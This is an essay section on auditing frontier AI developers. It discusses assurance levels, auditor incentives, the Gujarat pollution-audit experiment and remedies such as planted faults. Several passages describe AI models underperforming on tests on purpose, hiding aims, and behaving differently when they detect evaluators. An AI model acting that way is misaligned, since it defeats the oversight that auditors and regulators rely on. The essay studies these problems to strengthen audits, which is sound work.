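The most detailed proposal for frontier audits comes from a group led by AVERI, a non-profit institute founded by a former policy chief of OpenAI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The last column of this table applies them to the deception probe:

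| Level | Time | Access to the model | What auditors could check about the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with written reasoning and output scores | Whether the documents describe it, and whether the model deceives in the auditors' own tests |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to key systems, with samples of logs and training data | Whether they can reproduce the developer's results |
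| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, with the training data | Whether it works on other models and new kinds of deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous | As above, with tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Whether the developer swapped the probe or the model for the audit |

Starting at level 2, auditors may use model internals to investigate, for example, whether a model is deliberately underperforming on tests. Only level 3 lists comprehensive interpretability research among its methods. An auditor at level 1 takes most of the company's statements at face value, so a level 1 report that mentions the probe adds little evidence beyond the developer's own claims.

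Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered level 1 achievable and thought level 2 could be ready by mid-year if companies invested in it. They called level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible for now. They roughly estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at levels 3 and 4 several million dollars a year. Since $600,000 is about 0.1% of the Illinois law's revenue threshold, cost alone is a weak reason for having no audit.

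Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an audit can be right about the part it covers and still mislead. Suppose the probe passes every test on the public version of a model. The company may also run an internal version with more permissions and no probe, or change the model's tools or instructions a week after the audit. The probe may also work on single answers but fail when many copies of the model divide up a task. They therefore ask auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and to treat a finding as expired once any of its assumptions stops being true.

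Models may also behave differently during an audit than in ordinary use. Krywko describes work by Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, in which models did the same tasks for users with different stated identities. The models tended to be more cautious and reason at greater length with users they took to be employees of AI companies, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned recognising the person in their written reasoning, but newer ones no longer do. Auditors therefore have a reason to want activations as well as transcripts, though this doesn't show that current tools could detect such recognition in the activations.

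Brundage and colleagues' levels rank audits mostly by how much the auditors can see and how hard it would be to deceive them. But more access didn't reliably lead to better results in AuditBench, so an auditor could meet a level's access requirements and still miss a hidden aim. Brundage and colleagues partly allow for this by counting unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques among the uncertainties that remain at level 3. A report would be better if it also stated, next to its level, how often the auditors' methods found planted behaviours.

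### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the best-studied audit mandate for AI. Employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it, and notify the candidates. The law does not require anyone to explain how a tool works.

The main calculation is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

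For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers for bias audits and notices to candidates. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is violating the law, believes itself exempt or uses no such tool.

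The city's enforcement did little to clarify this. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the responsible city department. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Both reviews checked only whether the required documents were there, which is the easy part of enforcing an audit law.

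Illinois's law avoids one of these weaknesses because it applies above fixed thresholds of computing power and revenue, so a developer can't easily argue that it is exempt. Few companies meet those thresholds, so the attorney general will notice a missing report. It will be harder to notice that an auditor never ran the probe if the report is signed and filed on time.

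## Why evaluators settle for checklists, and what makes them look harder

An honest auditor may still never run the probe, perhaps because the law didn't require it, the client didn't offer to pay for it, and hardly anyone reading the report could tell it was missing. Similar pressures also affect developers and researchers, and only some involve money.

### The client chooses and pays

In most audit markets, the company under audit chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to rehire it. Auditors may therefore lose clients by reporting faults and gain them by being known as lenient. Standards can fall without anyone lying, because clients can keep returning to firms that agree to a narrow scope. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies,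 one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

AI developers have similar power over their assessors. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says developers may involve outsiders at whatever time and depth is most likely to produce meaningful results, which leaves developers to judge what is meaningful. Even evaluators that charge nothing need access. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as small outfits that survive on whatever access they can negotiate. Some evaluators depend on developers less. In the discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone from Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be disappointing but would not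 threaten Redwood's existence.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that those three evaluators and Goodfire would work inside the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on a pre-approved list. A critic NPR interviewed said that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

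Goodfire, the interpretability company among the four, is assessing OpenAI, but one of its investors is OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that Anthropic invested in April 2025. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring Goodfire or forming a partnership with it. These interests could bias Goodfire's findings in opposite directions. There is no evidence that either has affected its work, but readers of its findings should know about both.

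### Depth is expensive and hard to see

A developer can pay $1 million for a deep audit or $300,000 for a shallow one and, either way, announce that it passed an independent audit. If customers can't tell the difference, the cheaper auditor wins the contract. Experts may struggle to tell the difference too. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend. The European think tank interface warns that assessors' wide discretion over methods creates ways to bias the result.

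Reputation should help, since a careful auditor can charge more once people learn whose reports to trust. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence of this among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. But reputation wasn't enough to keep those auditors honest, and AI auditors have had much less time to build one.

### A listed step protects against blame

After a failure, auditors have to explain why they skipped a step on the list, but usually not why they skipped one that nobody had listed. Extra work can even count against the person who does it. In a study by Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016), *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, auditors rated a subordinate who had followed up a suspicious figure. They gave lower ratings when the follow-up found no error, even though investigating had been just as reasonable. Most deep inspections of AI models will probably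 find nothing, so this penalty matters a lot to anyone deciding whether to propose one.

An evaluator can also answer a checklist correctly and still leave out the problem. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, has a standard whose checklist asks whether evaluation staff also work for the company under assessment or its competitors. Bak-Coleman reports that one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during an assessment of Anthropic, and that the answer on the form was "No". That answer was true, and Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the question required. A less scrupulous evaluator could have answered "No" and disclosed nothing more.

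### Deadlines and scarce experts

In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2020) found that food-safety inspectors recorded fewer violations after a long day of inspecting and when an inspection was likely to run past their usual finishing time. Finding a fault creates more work, so people find fewer faults when they are tired or short of time.

AI assessors have little time to do what they are attempting. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviors such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining training, evaluations and internal use.

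It would be hard to send many more people, because most expertise in frontier safety is inside the companies that build the models, according to Fortune (2026). This also makes independence harder to achieve. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the movement of staff between evaluators, AI companies and the charities that fund safety work. For example, the chief executive of the evaluator Guidelight used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Long cooling-off periods would reduce such conflicts of interest, but would also exclude some of the people who know where to look.

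### What journals reward

Researchers get a better paper from a feature with a vivid label than from showing that the label failed on new text, and the failed replication may take as long to produce. *Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More Than Replicable Ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared papers that three large replication projects in psychology, economics and general science had tested. Those that failed to replicate had about 153 more citations on average than those that replicated. One explanation is that reviewers accept weaker evidence for more interesting results. Only 12% of the citations made after a failed replication mentioned the failure.

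Interpretability researchers do sometimes publish work that undercuts earlier claims. Google DeepMind published its negative results on sparse autoencoders, and a leading conference accepted Stander and colleagues' challenge to the matrix theory of permutations. But Stander and colleagues also offered a new theory, and their paper might have had more trouble getting accepted if it had shown only that the old one failed.

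### The auditor's choice

A small model helps to show which of these pressures a reform would change. Let C be the extra cost of a deep inspection, and p the chance that it finds a fault that the checklist would miss. Let B be the expected loss of future business from reporting that fault, and F the expected penalty for missing it. An auditor who cares only about money looks deeper if

C + pB < pF.

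Suppose a deep inspection costs an extra $700,000 and has a 5% chance of finding a fault. The client's future business is worth $5 million, and the auditor has a 40% chance of losing it after a bad report, so the expected loss from a bad report, B, is $2 million. A missed fault has a 5% chance of coming to light and costing the auditor $10 million, so the expected loss from missing a fault, F, is $500,000. Looking deeper costs an expected $700,000 + 0.05 × $2 million = $800,000 and saves an expected 0.05 × $500,000 = $25,000. Even if the inspection were free, the auditor would be better off not looking, because B is larger than F.

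Now suppose there is a 20% chance that someone repeats the inspection. This back-check exposes any auditor who skipped the work or hid a fault, and an exposed auditor loses $5 million in other business. Not looking therefore costs an expected $1 million more.

| Arrangement | Looking and reporting | Not looking |
|---|---|---|
| Client chooses the auditor | $800,000 | $25,000 |
| Higher flat fee | $800,000 | $25,000 |
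| Random assignment | $700,000 | $25,000 |
| Back-checks | $800,000 | $1,025,000 |
| Random assignment and back-checks | $700,000 | $1,025,000 |

The higher fee changes nothing, because the auditor receives it either way. Back-checks alone give the auditor a reason to look for faults but not to report them. An auditor who has found a fault expects to lose $2 million by reporting it and only $1.5 million by keeping quiet ($500,000 from the original penalty and $1 million from the back-check). With random assignment, reporting costs the auditor nothing, so the auditor looks for faults and reports them.

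The model leaves out professional pride and the fear of contributing to a disaster, which are probably strong motives for many people who choose to work in AI safety. Relying on these motives would be unwise if audits become an ordinary commercial service.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested almost exactly this combination on pollution audits. Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year. The regulator had to recertify auditors every two years, no auditor could serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and a false report could end an auditor's career. Plants paid about $480 for an audit, but proper measurements cost about $800 for a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

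The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

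Near the end, the colleges also checked some plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of those plants were within the limit for fine particles from boilers, but the colleges found that only 41% were. Auditors had reported 73% of the plants as emitting between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% were in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

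The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some false reporting remained, since auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of plants as just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the repeated readings.

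Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it, to 0.11.

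The plants got all the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 and benefits of $7,300 per plant, and they caution that the improvement might fade if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

### What carries over to AI

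Certification, rotation and threats of disqualification had all failed while plants still chose and paid their auditors. This is a reason to doubt that relying mainly on disclosure forms and codes of conduct would keep AI auditors independent.

The back-checks are harder to copy for AI models. Two engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney, but no instrument measures whether a model has a hidden aim. A second team could rerun an auditor's probe on new transcripts, or repeat an ablation with different random components. That would catch invented results and skipped work, but not a fault that both teams' methods miss.

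AI also has far fewer auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, whereas OpenAI announced four embedded assessors. An AI auditor may need months to learn how a developer's systems work, so assigning a new one every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated clients. The Gujarat plants cleaned up because they feared the regulator, which had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of them in the year before the study. More truthful audits may not make AI models safer if a bad report has no consequences.

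Financial auditing depends more on judgement than pollution readings do, so in that respect it is closer to evaluating interpretability claims. American inspectors re-examine the work of foreign auditors whose clients sell shares in the United States, but some countries have refused to let them in. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors the inspectors could reach with those they could not. Auditors within reach were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak internal controls. The countries may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it suggests that checking auditors can work even without a simple meter reading to check against.

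### Audit as ritual

Much of this fits an argument the accounting scholar Michael Power made in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). He argued that audits had spread through British institutions because they made people feel that someone was in control, even though there was little evidence that they improved anything. Auditors can't observe most of what a hospital or university does, so they examine its systems for checking itself. The institution responds by producing more records for them to examine. When an audit fails, people usually blame the particular auditor and demand more auditing.

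The White House accord fits this description rather well. It has four layers, and each of the top three can do its job by reading what the layer below has written, without anyone running the model.

Critics argue that Power's evidence was thin and that Power stretched the word "audit" to cover inspection and performance measurement. Bowerman, Raby and Humphrey (2000), in *In Search of the Audit Society*, looked for the pattern in British health care, policing and schools, and found much more mixed evidence. Gujarat also counts against the strongest reading of Power. The old audits there were close to pure ritual, but they reduced pollution after a change in who paid and who checked. Power's theory is most useful as a warning that audits become rituals when nobody tests them.

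### The dispute over AI auditors

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important risks and "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York City's audits of hiring tools, whose scope seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do. Even if an assessment was superficial, a certificate can protect a company by giving it something to show a court or a journalist.

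Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent review of auditors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably benefit from such rules, as the article discloses, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

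Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of auditing and verifying companies' claims about losing control of AI, because the claims are too vague to confirm or refute and there is no settled method for measuring the risk. Cotra would rather have outside investigators act like scientists, forming their own hypotheses and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Other researchers could then judge the evaluators too, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Cotra works at METR, which does such investigations, though the essay gives a personal view.

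Cotra's argument is stronger when the verdict is on a whole model. Accreditation certifies that someone can apply a method competently, which means little if nobody knows whether the method finds hidden aims. But some interpretability claims are already precise enough to audit. If a developer states that its probe catches 90% of deceptive answers on a given set of conversations, an accredited firm could check that now. Desai's rules would help ensure that the firm had no reason to be lenient. They could also require the firm to publish the evidence, which would address much of Cotra's concern.

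### What checklists do well

Checklists have sometimes helped a great deal in medicine. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item list at eight hospitals around the world. Staff had to pause and confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11% to 7%. The study compared the hospitals only with their own earlier results, so something else may have improved at the same time.

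The benefit of surgical checklists nearly disappeared when Ontario told all its hospitals to use them. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied 101 hospitals and found that deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, neither a statistically significant change. Hospitals reported very high compliance, but in an editorial published with the study, the surgeon Lucian Leape suggested that many teams had ticked the boxes without really using the list. A Norwegian trial that randomised the order in which surgical units adopted a checklist found far fewer complications, so the Ontario result probably reflects how hospitals introduced the list more than how well checklists work in general.

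Reporting standards have a similar record. MIAME, the 2001 standard for experiments on gene activity that Lan and colleagues cite as a precedent, calls for raw and processed data, along with details of the samples and methods. In *Repeatability of Published Microarray Gene Expression Analyses*, Ioannidis, Allison and colleagues (2009) tried to reproduce results from 18 papers in *Nature Genetics*, which required authors to follow the standard. They fully reproduced two, partly reproduced six and could not reproduce the other ten, mostly because data were missing or poorly described.

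So the requirement didn't ensure that authors supplied usable data, but without any data nobody could have tried to check the results. Around the same time, the statisticians Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes used largely public data to show that researchers at Duke University had mislabelled samples in studies meant to guide cancer treatment. Hospitals were already running trials based on that work, and later stopped them.

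A checklist works best for steps that people know how to do but tend to forget, such as comparing a probe with a text-only baseline, trying several random seeds and naming the exact checkpoint. Much of the weak evidence in interpretability would improve if every paper included these steps. But a good checklist can at most leave evaluators time to look for faults that nobody has imagined.

### Remedies

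Most of the proposed remedies have a record in some other field, but AI developers and regulators have tried few of them:

| Remedy | Where people have tried it | Use in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Pollution audits in Gujarat | Proposed |
| Pooled funding | Pollution audits in Gujarat | Proposed |
| Planted faults | Medical laboratories, airport security | Research, and Anthropic's test of its own audit |
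| Published evidence | Gene-activity research | Partial, with redactions |
| Paid replication | Cancer biology | Mostly unpaid and informal |
| Liability and insurance | Financial auditing, steam boilers | Mostly proposed |

**Random assignment and pooled funding.** Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reports that the regulator's revised rules cited it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes something similar for AI. Developers would pay fees into a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. The fee would be optional, so a developer that feared a strict auditor could presumably stay out.

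Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* also calls for independent funding, because small assessors can easily come to depend on the companies they assess. Donations aren't a complete answer, since donors may own shares in AI companies. Government control also has risks, so whoever assigns the auditors needs protection from politicians as well as from developers. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US government's AI testing centre, which is supposed to be independent, were asked to report informally to a White House office.

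Planted faults seem the most promising replacement for Gujarat's back-checks, because whoever planted the fault knows the answer. American medical laboratories must regularly analyse samples whose contents are known to the test's organisers. In 2015, undercover testers reportedly got banned items past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Reviewing the screeners' paperwork would not have revealed that failure rate.

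A regulator could occasionally slip a model with a planted behaviour into an AI auditor's work. This could expose auditors who don't look, even if the available methods are weak. An auditor who never looks would miss five planted behaviours in a row, but a careful one who finds 58% of them, as the best tool did in AuditBench, would have only a 0.42⁵, or about 1.3%, chance of doing so, assuming the results are independent. The regulator would have to include harmless models too, or auditors could pass by flagging everything. It would also have to keep changing the planted behaviours, since laboratories that recognise a test sample may take extra care with it, and AI auditors could learn to look only for the usual ones.

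Evaluators already publish some of their evidence. METR published a long account of the Hugging Face incident with a section on its methods, though Cotra acknowledges that it left out the prompts and code. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which is valuable even when the findings are secret. But publication doesn't provide money for anyone to read the evidence closely.

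**Paid replication.** The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology had funding to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers, but after eight years it had completed only 50, from 23 papers. The repeated effects were typically 85% smaller than the originals. No paper described any of the 193 experiments in enough detail to repeat it without asking the original researchers for more. Repeating an interpretability experiment on an open model should be much cheaper, since it often needs only code and rented computing time. A funder could pay for one replication of every finding that a developer cites in a safety case, and pay the same whether or not the finding holds up. For closed models, the developer would have to give the replicators access.

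**Liability and insurance.** AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises laws under which developers would choose and pay licensed private certifiers. A California bill that would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits failed. Connecticut has passed a pilot in which certification would help a company in court without fully shielding it. The article proposes compulsory insurance instead. An insurer that misjudges a model loses its own money, so it has a reason to inspect carefully, much as insurers of steam boilers came to inspect them.

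Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which inspections worked. AI insurers have no comparable record of catastrophes, and their losses are capped at the policy limit, however much damage the model does. Insurance therefore seems better suited to frequent, moderate harms, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's data. Making auditors liable would raise F in the inequality, but if courts accepted a completed checklist as proof of reasonable care, auditors would have even more reason to stop there. They would have a reason to look harder if courts instead asked whether they would have found a fault that another team had planted.
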